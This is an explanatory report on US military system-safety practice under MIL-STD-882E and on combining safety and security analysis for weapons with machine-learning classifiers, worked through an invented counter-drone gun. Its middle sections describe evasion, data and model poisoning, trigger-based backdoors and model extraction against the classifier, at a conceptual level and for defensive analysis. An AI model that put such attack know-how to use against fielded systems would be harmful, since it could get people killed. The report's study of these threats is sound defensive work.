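# Analysing safety and security hazards together when weapon systems use machine learning

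## How the US military rates safety risk, and how learned components are attacked

System safety engineers look for ways a system could accidentally kill or injure people, wreck equipment or damage the environment, then remove those dangers or reduce the risk. The US military does this under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), which replaced an edition from 2000. It applies to a whole weapon, including software, from first design to disposal. For each danger, engineers estimate how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. Together, these estimates give a risk level, which an official with the right authority must accept before the weapon goes into use.

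The standard was written with failures and human errors in mind. Many newer systems contain a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data by machine learning instead of writing it as rules. A typical example is software trained on thousands of labelled pictures to recognise objects in camera images. Such a part can fail by accident, like any other, but an enemy can also make it fail. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering*, a short public account of the discipline, lists artificial intelligence and autonomy among the reasons system safety has to develop further.

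Learned components fit badly into ordinary safety engineering even without an adversary, because engineers usually start from a specification and check the product against it. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that designers usually cannot write a formal specification for a learned model, because the model learns its categories from training examples. The model can therefore learn something different from what the designers intended, and it typically still makes some errors even on test data that resembles the training data. The same survey cites a review of car software by Salay and colleagues, who found that about 40% of software safety methods do not apply to machine-learning models.

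The current edition of the standard includes Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, which GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists as the most recent. According to the list of changes in Hales (2023), *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, most add the protection of civilians to the standard's aims, definitions and requirements, and the rest update references and tidy wording. The list has no entry for the risk tables or the definitions of hazard and mishap, so the 2012 versions of those should still apply. A bigger revision may come. A technical group had counted 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, according to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, but a new edition would follow only if a joint working group recommends one and the Defense Standardization Council approves it.

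### A counter-drone gun

In this invented example, a truck-mounted gun is parked beside a site that it defends against drones. The two cases described here and all their figures are also invented.

Sensors on the truck detect and track objects in the air. A classifier, the gun's learned component, labels each tracked object, for example as "hostile drone" or "crewed aircraft". An identification-friend-or-foe (IFF) interrogator sends a coded radio query towards the object, and a friendly aircraft with a working transponder answers automatically. A display shows the results to an operator, and the gun cannot fire until the operator consents.

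In case 1 the gun shoots down a friendly helicopter with its crew aboard. For this to happen, the classifier has to mislabel the helicopter, the IFF check has to fail to stop the shot, and the operator has to consent.

In case 2 the classifier fails to label a hostile drone, and the drone hits the site. Much less has to go wrong for this to happen than for a wrong shot, because the checks that guard against a wrong shot don't prevent a missed one. The IFF interrogator can only confirm friends, so it can't distinguish a hostile drone from a bird, since neither replies. The operator gets no prompt to consent to a shot.

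Either case could happen by chance, for example because of haze or because an aircraft type was missing from the training pictures. An enemy could also cause either one.

### Hazards, mishaps and causal factors

Three definitions are central to the standard. The Department of Defense defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A mishap is an event or series of events that results in "unintentional" harm of these kinds. The word "unintentional" fits poorly when an attacker causes the harm deliberately. A causal factor is a mechanism that triggers the hazard.

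For the gun, one hazard is that it can fire on an aircraft the classifier has mislabelled. The mishap is shooting down the helicopter. The causal factors are whatever makes the label wrong and whatever lets the error go uncaught, such as dirt on a lens, a gap in the training data, or a failed transponder on the helicopter. One hazard can have many causal factors, and much of the work in a safety analysis is finding them.

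The standard's definitions clearly cover learned components, though they don't mention them by name. The Department's definition of software includes computer data as well as computer instructions, and a trained classifier is mostly data, a large set of numbers that training has adjusted. Its definition of a system also includes personnel, so the gun's operator is part of the analysis.

### The eight elements of the process

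When a contract invokes the standard without naming particular tasks, the standard's definitions and general requirements are the mandatory minimum. Those requirements centre on an eight-element process. Engineers usually work through the elements in order, but may have to repeat some.

1. Document the approach. The program manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards within the wider engineering effort, which requirements apply, and how officials will formally accept risks. They also set up a hazard tracking system, the program's record of hazards, risk ratings, safeguards and acceptances, to which both the government and the contractor have access.
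2. Identify hazards. Engineers work through the hardware, the software, the interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the surroundings. They draw on records of past mishaps and on lessons from similar systems, which for a new kind of classifier may be few.
3. Assess the risk. For each hazard, engineers give the possible mishap a severity category and a probability level, across all of the system's modes, so that maintenance and transport count along with firing.
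4. Identify mitigation measures. Engineers list possible safeguards and estimate how far each would reduce the risk.
5. Reduce the risk. The program chooses among the safeguards by cost, feasibility and effectiveness, puts them in place and reports progress at technical reviews.
6. Verify and validate. Engineers check, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, that each safeguard is really there and that it works.
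7. Accept the risk. Before people, equipment or the environment face a known hazard, the risk acceptance authority (the official who may accept a risk of that level) has to accept what remains. For Serious and High risks a user representative, who speaks for the people who will operate the weapon or stand near it, has to concur formally beforehand.
8. Manage the risk over the weapon's life. After fielding, the program office keeps the hazard tracking system up to date and watches for changes. If a risk turns out to be higher than anyone had thought, it needs formal acceptance again.

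The fourth element comes with a ranking of safeguards, which the Department calls the design order of precedence. The best option is to choose a design that removes the hazard, which could mean replacing the gun with a net launcher too weak to bring down a helicopter. The second is to change the design so that the mishap becomes less severe or less likely, perhaps by restricting the directions in which the barrel can point. Engineered features rank third, such as a switch that blocks firing on any object that returns a friendly IFF reply, and warning devices rank fourth. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programs should avoid relying on those alone where the mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical, the two worst severity categories.

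Under the eighth element, retraining the classifier is a software change, so it prompts another review of the gun's hazards. It is less clear whether a new enemy technique does the same, because it raises the gun's risk without changing the gun. The Department's list of changes to watch includes hardware, software, users, missions and mishap data. It does not mention adversaries, though the list is explicitly open-ended.

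A hazard may also be given several ratings over its life. The initial risk is the first assessment, which stays fixed as a baseline. The target risk is the level the program manager plans to reach once the safeguards are in place. An event risk applies to one configuration during one event, such as a live-fire test, so the same hazard in a gun can have different ratings on the test range and in the field.

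### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

Severity has four categories. A mishap needs to meet only one of the criteria in a row to belong there.

| Severity category | What the mishap could result in |
| --- | --- |
| Catastrophic (1) | A death, a permanent total disability, significant environmental harm that is irreversible, or a loss of $10M or more |
| Critical (2) | A permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental harm, or a loss of at least $1M but under $10M |
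| Marginal (3) | An injury or illness that costs at least one work day, moderate and reversible environmental harm, or a loss of at least $100K but under $1M |
| Negligible (4) | An injury or illness that costs no work day, minimal environmental harm, or a loss under $100K |

The top category is very broad. It includes a mishap that kills one person, one that kills fifty, and one that destroys a $10M radar without hurting anyone.

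Probability has six levels, with separate wordings for a single item and for a whole fleet.

| Probability level | For one item over its life | For the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent (A) | Likely to happen often | Happens continuously |
| Probable (B) | Will happen several times | Will happen frequently |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to happen at some time | Will happen several times |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect |
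| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that one may assume it will not happen | Unlikely but possible |
| Eliminated (F) | Cannot happen | Cannot happen |

The Department of Defense generally prefers representative data on how often something happens, and an appendix gives example numbers for the levels. Where there are no data, analysts use the verbal descriptions. There are additional tables for software, because the Department considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. Level F is only for hazards that are no longer present, so training and warnings cannot move a mishap there. For example, training the gun's operator to look twice before consenting might make case 1 less likely, but it would not count as eliminating the hazard.

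A risk assessment code combines a severity category with a probability level. For example, 1C means Catastrophic severity and Occasional probability. A matrix then maps each code to a risk level.

| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) | Eliminated (F) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
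| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

In Case 1 a helicopter crew dies, so the mishap belongs in the Catastrophic row, and its risk level depends only on probability. The risk is High if the mishap is Occasional or more likely, Serious if it is Remote, and Medium if it is Improbable. The choice between High and Serious can therefore depend on whether the mishap is judged "likely to happen at some time" (Occasional) or "unlikely but possible" (Remote). That judgement is already hard when the cause is a worn bearing, and it is much harder when the cause is a person who chooses when to strike.

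Programs may use tailored tables if their part of the Department formally approves them, so rating terms can differ between programs. Under the tailored matrix at AEDC, an Air Force test organisation, a risk that the standard rates Serious is called Medium, and the head of a group or division can approve it. Anyone comparing ratings from two programs needs to know which matrix each one used.

### Who does the work

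The program manager is the government official who has the authority to develop, produce and sustain the weapon and who reports on its cost, schedule and performance. According to *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a lead systems engineer works under the program manager and applies MIL-STD-882E. That duty comes from Instruction 5000.88 on engineering, which replaced the systems engineering part of the department's older acquisition rules (Department of Defense, 2020). Safety engineers look for hazards, trace causal factors, propose ratings and safeguards, and keep the hazard tracking system current.

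Security testers play the enemy, trying to break into the weapon system or fool it, and report what worked. A safety engineer asks how often a part fails, while a tester who has found a way in tends to assume that a capable enemy will find it too.

The Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems calls for system safety, cybersecurity and protection against tampering, according to DeLuca and Vega's summary, and it charges the research and engineering office with reducing the risks of unintended engagements and of interference by unauthorized parties. For the gun, a single event could be both an unintended engagement and unauthorized interference. The approvals are still separate, with a risk acceptance authority accepting the safety risk and an authorizing official accepting the cybersecurity risk and permitting the system to operate.

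### Evasion, poisoning and theft

Security testers have a fairly settled vocabulary for attacks on learned components, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) set out in a taxonomy. Its criteria for sorting attacks include the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and the access the attacker needs. For a weapon, access is the most useful of these because it indicates where an enemy would have to be and when.

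An evasion attack alters what a learned component senses in use so that it gives a wrong output. In the textbook version, the attacker changes an image too slightly for people to notice, yet the component labels it wrongly. The attacker needs control over the input, which an enemy has when the gun's sensors are tracking its own drone. It can change the drone's shape, paint or way of flying without coming near the truck. Case 2 is therefore a natural target for evasion. Case 1 is harder to attack this way, since the enemy would have to change how someone else's helicopter appears to the sensors.

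Some evasion attacks need only query access, meaning the attacker can submit inputs and observe outputs without knowing what is inside the model. An enemy who flies cheap drones past the site and watches whether the gun turns towards them has a slow, crude form of query access.

A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the model later gives wrong outputs. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training set and inserts or modifies examples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. NIST finds model poisoning most prevalent in federated learning, where many parties jointly train one model by sending their updates to a server, and in supply chains, where a supplier can add malicious code to a model. The attacker needs access to people, files or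 suppliers, possibly years before the gun reaches the field.

A backdoor is the hardest form of poisoning to catch when testing the gun. The poisoned classifier behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, perhaps a painted pattern, and then gives the label the attacker wants, so tests on ordinary pictures will not reveal it. The attacker has to act twice, once during training and again in the field to present the trigger.

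Model extraction, the theft of a model, also needs query access. The attacker submits many inputs, records the outputs and uses the pairs to build a copy. An enemy who captures a truck could instead read the model directly from its computer. Theft does not cause an accident by itself, and NIST classifies extraction as a privacy breach. It affects safety indirectly, because an enemy with a copy can rehearse evasion attacks as often as it likes without the gun's crew seeing any sign of it.

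An attacker with query access can also delay a model's output by feeding it inputs that take unusually long to process. Case 2 can occur without a wrong label, because a label that arrives after the drone has hit is no better than a wrong one.

Researchers have attacked learned components under real-world conditions. NIST cites manipulated images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, and stop signs that a classifier classified as speed limit signs. None of NIST's real-world examples involves a weapon, so they show that such attacks are possible, but not how often one would succeed against a gun whose classifier is backed by an IFF interrogator and an operator.

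The NIST taxonomy excludes conventional break-ins, such as an attack on the computer that runs the model. These belong to ordinary cybersecurity, and a security tester working on the gun would have to cover them as well. The taxonomy also excludes failures that happen without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, which the safety standard is meant to address. The crew dies whether the classifier mislabels their helicopter because of haze or because of a poisoned training set, but safety engineers are responsible for the first cause and security testers for the second.

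## Deciding whether an attack counts as a safety hazard

Safety engineers first have to decide whether a poisoned training set counts as a safety hazard, and the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E leaves this open. It defines a mishap by "unintentional" harm, and a hazard as a condition that could lead to an "unplanned event". But an enemy who poisons the gun's classifier has planned the event and intends the harm, so if a helicopter crew dies as a result, it isn't obvious that their deaths are a mishap. The standard doesn't specify whose intentions count, so its definitions can be read narrowly, to exclude attacks, or widely, to include them.

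### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, intentional harm is not a mishap, so other specialists deal with enemy action. Cybersecurity staff handle tampering and break-ins, and survivability engineers work on whether the weapon and its crew can survive enemy fire.

Much of the text supports this. In the foreword, the Department of Defense commits to protecting people from "accidental" death and property from "accidental" destruction. It also states twice that it does not intend to make system safety staff responsible for managing hazards in other disciplines.

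Treating every harm an enemy might cause as a hazard would also be impractical. The hazard tracking system for a gun truck would have to include artillery, mines and snipers. Safety engineers have no special knowledge of these threats, and the extra entries would make hazards such as faulty wiring harder to notice.

### The wide reading

On the wide reading, "unintentional" means unintended by the people who own and operate the system. The best argument for this reading is that a weapons standard needs the word to mean that anyway. *Leveraging System Safety to Improve System Security* (Reed and McEvilley, 2018) points out that weapons deliver lethal force with the intent to cause harm. When the gun destroys a hostile drone, the damage is intended, and nobody would call it a mishap. When the operator consents to fire on a helicopter that the display shows as a drone, he means to destroy the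 target, but the result is still a mishap because he did not mean to kill the crew. So even without an enemy, engineers already use "unintentional" to mean harm that the owner didn't want.

The Department's definition of a mishap also doesn't depend only on intention, since it includes environmental damage from planned events. This point is weak, however, because someone who reads the definition narrowly can reply that the Department needed an explicit exception because planned harm is otherwise excluded.

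The definition of a causal factor gives the wide reading more support, because it covers mechanisms that trigger a hazard and does not mention intent. The hazard in case 1 exists with or without an enemy and is already in the tracking system because of haze. Poisoning is one more mechanism that can trigger it. If engineers leave poisoning out, the hazard stays in the record, but its risk rating may be too low.

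Safety engineers already consider some effects of enemy fire. The Department lists insensitive munitions requirements first among its examples of requirements that a program must identify. These munitions are designed so that heat, bullets or fragments are less likely to set them off, and in a war many of the bullets and fragments come from the enemy.

Some practitioners already assume the wide reading. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, lists causal factors taken from Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School. Those that arise after deployment include operator error, inaccurate models and adversarial attacks such as hacking, deception and the insertion of false data. Those that arise before deployment include corrupted and mislabelled training data, and the list does not distinguish careless labelling from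 sabotage. Green was speaking for himself and not for the Department, so his talk is evidence of how a practitioner thinks rather than of what the standard requires.

### Trying both readings on the gun

Suppose an enemy poisons the training data to get friendly helicopters shot down, and in case 1 the attack succeeds. On the narrow reading, this is not a mishap, because the enemy intended to kill the crew.

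Suppose an enemy tampers with a gun's classifier only to make its own drones pass as crewed aircraft. As a side effect, the classifier labels some helicopters as drones, and the gun shoots one down, killing the crew. Nobody intended those deaths, including the enemy, so they count as a mishap even under a narrow definition that excludes intentional harm. Yet the gun, the tampering and the deaths could be the same if the enemy had meant to kill the crew. A classification that depends on the saboteur's intent is not much use to an engineer who is trying to make the gun safer. Investigators may also never find out what the saboteur wanted, or even whether there was one.

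In case 2, the enemy intends the drone to hit the site, so on the narrow reading the damage is never a mishap, even if nobody tampered with the classifier and haze hid the drone. That seems wrong if people at the site were relying on the gun. But on the wide reading, the damage can't count as a mishap simply because the site's owner did not intend it, since that test would make every successful enemy strike a mishap.

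How to classify case 2 depends on whether the gun did what it was supposed to do. If the drone is faster than anything the gun was designed to stop, the gun worked properly, and its failure to stop the drone is only a mission failure. If the gun should have been able to stop that type of drone at that range but the classifier missed it, the outcome is both a mission failure and a mishap, because a protective function failed and people may have died as a result.

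The Department's definition of a safety-critical function gives this some support. It includes functions whose "failure to operate" or incorrect operation directly results in a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. Engineers already treat a vehicle's fire suppression system that fails to go off as a safety problem, even though the fire causes the deaths. By the same reasoning, the gun's failure could count as a safety problem even though the drone kills the people at the site.

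This division of case 2 works only if the program has written down which drones the gun should stop, at what ranges and in what weather. Even if designers can't formally specify what the model has learned, they can at least specify the conditions under which people at the site may rely on it.

### Defining safety and security by what is lost

Reed and McEvilley, presenting for the Pentagon's research and engineering office, define safety and security by the losses each covers, which avoids the question of intention. Their definition of safety, taken from the standard, is freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Their definition of security includes all of these losses and adds the loss of data or information and the loss of a capability, function or process, so every safety loss is also a security loss. They list attack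 and subversion as causal factors alongside error, fault and failure.

Under these definitions, the crew's deaths in case 1 are both a safety loss and a security loss. So are any deaths at the site in case 2, but the loss of the gun's ability to defend the site is only a security loss. If an enemy steals a copy of the classifier, that is also only a security loss.

This is a sensible way to show why safety engineers and security testers should talk to each other, but it has limits as a guide to the standard. Reed and McEvilley called these "working definitions" and mainly wanted to bring safety methods into security engineering, after a series of workshops on making weapons resilient to cyberattack. Their definitions also don't limit what a program should count as a hazard. An enemy shell that kills the gun's crew is a loss for both fields, but few people want to record every enemy shell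 in a hazard tracking system.

Change 1 to the standard, from 2023, also makes the narrow reading harder to defend, because it weakens the argument that the standard does not cover harm done in combat. Hales traces the change to a Department action plan on civilian harm, which called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as a way to abort a munition after launch. The plan also aimed to reduce the risk of misidentifying targets, which is what goes wrong in case 1.

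The new definition of civilian harm covers civilian deaths, civilian injuries and damage to civilian objects that result from military operations during hostilities. It does not contain the word "unintentional". If the helicopter in case 1 were a civilian air ambulance and the gun shot it down in wartime, the deaths would fit this definition whether haze or an enemy had misled the classifier.

Still, the Department did not change its definition of a mishap. The requirements on civilian harm appear as another example of requirements that a program should identify, and Hales lists no change that makes an attack a causal factor. Change 1 is good evidence that the Department wants safety engineers to consider harm in combat, but only indirect evidence that it wants them to consider enemy manipulation.

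### A scoping rule for the safety plan

A program doesn't have to wait for the Department to clear this up. When the program manager and the contractor document their approach to system safety, they can write down how they interpret "unintentional". They can't replace the definition, because it is mandatory. The permission that the Department of Defense gives programs to tailor the risk tables does not extend to the definitions of hazard and mishap. So the rule has to be an interpretation. For the gun, it might read:

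The hazard analysis includes an attack as a causal factor if the attack could make the system cause death, injury or damage that its owner and operators do not intend. It also includes an attack that could stop the system from performing a protective function when people may rely on that function. The attacker's intentions do not matter. Survivability analysis covers harm from enemy weapons that involves no failure or manipulation of this system. Cybersecurity analysis covers attacks that cause only a loss of information or capability, and the cybersecurity team reports any that would make an included attack easier. A newly demonstrated attack of an included kind counts as a change that requires a review.

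Here is how the narrow reading and this rule would sort some events involving the gun.

| Event | Mishap on the narrow reading? | Under the scoping rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haze misleads the classifier and the gun shoots down a helicopter | Yes | Hazard analysis |
| A poisoned classifier leads the gun to shoot down a helicopter | Only if the enemy did not intend the deaths | Hazard analysis |
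| Haze hides a drone that the gun should have stopped | No | Hazard analysis, and also a mission failure |
| A painted pattern hides a drone that the gun should have stopped | No | Hazard analysis, and also a mission failure |
| A drone is too fast for a gun that is working as designed | No | Mission failure only |
| An enemy shell kills the gun's crew | No | Survivability analysis |
| An enemy copies the classifier | No | Cybersecurity analysis, with a report to the safety engineers |

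Cases 1 and 2 both belong in the joint analysis under this rule, whether or not an enemy has interfered with the classifier.

The most serious drawback of counting attacks as hazards is the risk to secrecy. A hazard tracking system that describes working attacks on a gun would be very useful to an enemy, and both the contractor and the government have access to it. The Department does require "appropriate controls on data management" for that access. A program could keep the technical details in a restricted file and put only the attack's effect in the main record.

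Counting an attack as a safety hazard would not mean that safety engineers take over the security testers' job. The security testers would still find the attacks, and the two kinds of risk acceptance would stay separate. The Department already asks all disciplines that use its method to coordinate, because a safeguard designed for one can create hazards in another. For example, a security feature that shuts down the classifier at any sign of tampering would protect helicopters but leave the site undefended. Hales lists the part of the standard on coordination among those that Change 1 reformatted and clarified, so a plan should cite the current text.

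### What US policy requires now

Current US policy calls for both safety and security in weapons that use machine learning, but mostly in separate documents. Directive 3000.09 (2023), on autonomy in weapon systems, comes closest to joining them because it covers both. It also requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes from the Congressional Research Service.

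On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update that directive and required a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Department does not appear to have announced an update by December. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), the memorandum also sets out a policy of "assurance", under which AI systems should be reliable, controllable and protected from unauthorized interference. An updated directive could easily treat accidents and attacks together on that basis, though the order to update it doesn't specifically call for this.

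The operator's role in the gun system may change too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If a future version of the gun fired unless its operator objected in time, there would be one less safeguard to prevent a poisoned label from causing the death of a helicopter crew.

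The most detailed security document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). It applies to every AI system the Department operates, but not retroactively to systems already in use. Users are meant to read it together with Directive 3000.09. Most of it is guidance and best practice, and parts of the Department may choose how to meet the underlying requirements.

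The guide bases security objectives on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A cybersecurity team would therefore record a poisoned classifier as a loss of integrity, and a label that arrives too late as a loss of availability. Someone would still have to work out that the poisoned classifier could get a helicopter crew killed and that the late label could let a drone through.

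One use of the guide has since become compulsory. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. When parts of the Department develop proprietary software, they may now use only formally authorized AI tools that were developed with the guide's cybersecurity requirements. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, such as the code that blocks the gun from firing on a friendly aircraft. The rule concerns tools for writing software, so it does not make the guide compulsory for the gun's own classifier.

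*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, requires something broader: a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI and machine learning within 180 days. The act became law on 18 December 2025, so the policy was due by 16 June 2026. It must address threats that include model tampering, model extraction, supply chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", in which an attacker hides malicious code in a saved model file. The list isn't exhaustive, but it omits evasion, the easiest attack to imagine against the gun. The section does not mention mishaps or safety.

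Congress also wanted a report by 31 August 2026 on how well the Department's existing practices work and where they fall short. The report goes to the two Armed Services Committees, and the section does not require anyone to publish it. It is unclear whether the Department met either deadline. The September instruction still relied on the 2025 guide for its AI cybersecurity requirements, which suggests that a new policy had not replaced the guide by then.

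### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

The newest policy would directly affect a gun like this one. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to get counter-drone systems to their operators sooner. Officials who approve these systems must treat delay itself as a risk and give interim or conditional approval when testing indicates low or manageable risk. A single process for permission to operate should cut approval times for tested systems to days or weeks.

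The memorandum also limits repeat safety reviews. According to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Department's press release, a service that has reviewed a weapon's safety may not repeat the review for an identical configuration and use unless a "material change" has brought a new risk. Retraining the classifier changes the configuration, so it should still allow a new review. A new enemy paint pattern doesn't change the gun, so an official in a hurry could reasonably conclude that no review is necessary. In that case, the last sentence of the scoping rule lets a program argue that a newly demonstrated attack is a material change, though the memorandum doesn't require anyone to agree.

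The Department added that the memorandum does not authorize compromising the safety of the public or service members. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 10 November that Hegseth had since issued a corrected copy, so programs should also check the exact wording.

### The slow revision of the standard

The Air Force drafted a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. Green quotes its cover letter, which calls the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". According to the letter, engineers had long analysed software on the assumption that it was deterministic (the same input always gives the same result), but this no longer held. The draft added AI to the process for assuring software safety and defined some AI safety tasks for contractors, but its AI criticality index was unfinished.

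The Department did not issue that draft. In February 2021 it decided to set up a joint working group. The law requires federal agencies to use standards from outside the government where practical, so the group had to consider whether one could replace MIL-STD-882E. Hales reports that the group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation, an industry standard called GEIA-STD-0010. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and gave too little guidance on analysing hardware, software and people.

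In May 2023 the group's technical members then began looking for gaps in MIL-STD-882E itself, which they expected to take two or three months. They produced the list of 62 gaps, and DeLuca and Vega describe six meetings scheduled for August to October 2024 to go through it with the voting members. DeLuca and Vega don't say what the gaps are, so it is not clear whether the word "unintentional" is among them. If the revision goes ahead, the Air Force will make some of the changes in MIL-STD-882F and leave others for a later edition, MIL-STD-882G.

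The Department does not appear to have issued MIL-STD-882F by December 2026. The better evidence is an Air Force supplement dated 1 May 2026, which sets working rules for safety staff and still refers them to MIL-STD-882E. EverySpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*, listed that edition as active and showed no later one in March 2026, but this is weak evidence because the entry also omits Change 1. For now, a program that wants its hazard analysis to include attacks has to write that into its own safety plan.

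## Choosing a method for analysing safety and security together

A program that includes attacks on the gun's classifier in its hazard analysis needs a way to analyse them. Safety engineers and security testers each have their own methods, and researchers have proposed many ways to combine these, a practice called co-engineering. Most proposals belong to one of four families: running two separate analyses with planned exchanges between them, adding threats to a table of failures, joining fault trees to attack trees, or using systems-theoretic process analysis, which starts from commands that could cause harm.

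MIL-STD-882E largely leaves the choice of technique to the contractor and the program manager, although it has numbered analysis tasks that a contract can call for. Two of these tasks matter most here. In functional hazard analysis (Task 208), engineers list what the system does and work out what would happen if a function failed, malfunctioned or happened at the wrong time. The severity of the result determines which functions are safety-critical. In system hazard analysis (Task 205), engineers study the whole system, including the interfaces between its parts, human error, failures that share a cause, and events that are dangerous only in combination.

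For case 1, the Task 208 analysis should include the possibility that mislabelling a helicopter leads to a Catastrophic mishap, and the Task 205 analysis should show how the wrong label could get past both the IFF check and the operator.

### Two analyses with planned exchanges

Civil aviation and the car industry both keep safety and security apart, and have the two teams exchange results as they go.

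For safety, aircraft makers follow the ARP4761 guideline. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) lists its analyses, which include functional hazard analysis, fault trees and a search for common causes. For security, they follow DO-326A, a process for protecting aircraft against deliberate electronic interference. Safety assessors tell security assessors which dangerous conditions they have found and how severe each would be. Security assessors then look for ways that someone could cause those conditions, and report back.

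Car makers use ISO 26262 for hazards that come from malfunctions. Engineers give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which determines how strictly they have to develop the parts involved. Car makers use ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity. Engineers following it work out what damage an attacker could do, including injuries, and how feasible each route of attack is. ISO 26262 requires a company to keep its safety and cybersecurity staff in contact, but doesn't prescribe a shared method.

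For case 1, the exchange might go like this:

1. Safety engineers carry out the functional hazard analysis. They record that a wrong label could get a helicopter crew killed, and that they rely on the IFF check and the operator to catch it.
2. They give this record to the security testers.
3. The testers look for ways to cause the wrong label or defeat the safeguards. They might report that a supplier could poison the training data, and that someone who broke into the truck's computer could change labels and suppress IFF replies at the same time.
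4. The safety engineers had assumed that a wrong label and a missing IFF reply were unrelated. They correct this in the system hazard analysis and look for a safeguard that doesn't depend on the same computer.
5. Each team tells the other about later changes before anyone approves them.

The program gets two complete analyses, each in a form that the official who must accept it will recognise. However, a problem can go unnoticed if each team assumes it is the other's responsibility.

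Learned components are especially likely to create hazards that separate safety and security standards miss. DO-326A covers unauthorized electronic interaction with an aircraft, which doesn't include an enemy painting his own drone. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a classifier that mislabels a helicopter in haze may be working as trained. The car industry covers harm without a malfunction in another standard, ISO 21448. If a program copied these arrangements for the gun, it would have to decide who examines the training data. Otherwise the safety engineers may treat it as a security matter, while the testers treat it as quality control.

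The exchange also has to happen early. *Enhancing Cybersecurity and Cyber Resiliency of Weapon Systems* (Snyder and Heitzenrater, 2024), a RAND report first drafted in 2022, found that the Air Force relied too much on the Risk Management Framework, the Pentagon's process for assessing and approving a system's cybersecurity. Programs largely carried it out after the systems engineering. If the gun's testers don't discover until then that one computer handles both the labels and the IFF replies, the design will be expensive to change.

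### Failure tables with threats added

In failure mode and effects analysis, a long-established safety method, engineers make a table of the ways each component of a system could fail and the effects of each failure. Failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) adds attacks to the same table.

*Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which analysts list the components, pick one, and identify its failure modes and threat modes. For each mode, they work out the effect, its severity and the possible causes, then multiply a likelihood score by the severity to get a risk number. To find the threats, analysts use STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six kinds of attack: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

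Part of the table for case 1 might look like this.

| Component | Failure or threat mode | Cause | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | Failure: labels a helicopter as a hostile drone | Too few helicopters in the training pictures | The display shows a target |
| Classifier | Threat (tampering): labels a helicopter as a hostile drone | Poisoned training data | The display shows a target |
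| IFF interrogator | Failure: receives no reply | Broken transponder on the helicopter | Nothing identifies the helicopter as friendly |
| IFF interrogator | Threat (denial of service): receives no reply | An enemy jams the query | Nothing identifies the helicopter as friendly |

The table usefully puts accidental and deliberate causes of the same effect next to each other. But none of these rows is enough to cause the mishap on its own, and the table does not show which rows have to occur together. Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, found this limitation when they tried FMVEA, which mostly led them to failures and attacks that affect a single component. They also warn that analysts can fill in the safety and security parts independently and overlook how the two interact.

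Security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment (SAHARA) extends the car industry's method instead. Engineers first do the usual ISO 26262 hazard analysis. They then list attacks with STRIDE and score each one by the resources and know-how it requires and by how critical the threat is. Only the most critical threats, those that could defeat a safety goal, receive further safety analysis. Poisoning the gun's classifier would qualify because it could kill a crew, but stealing a copy of the classifier probably would not, even though the copy could help with a deadly attack later.

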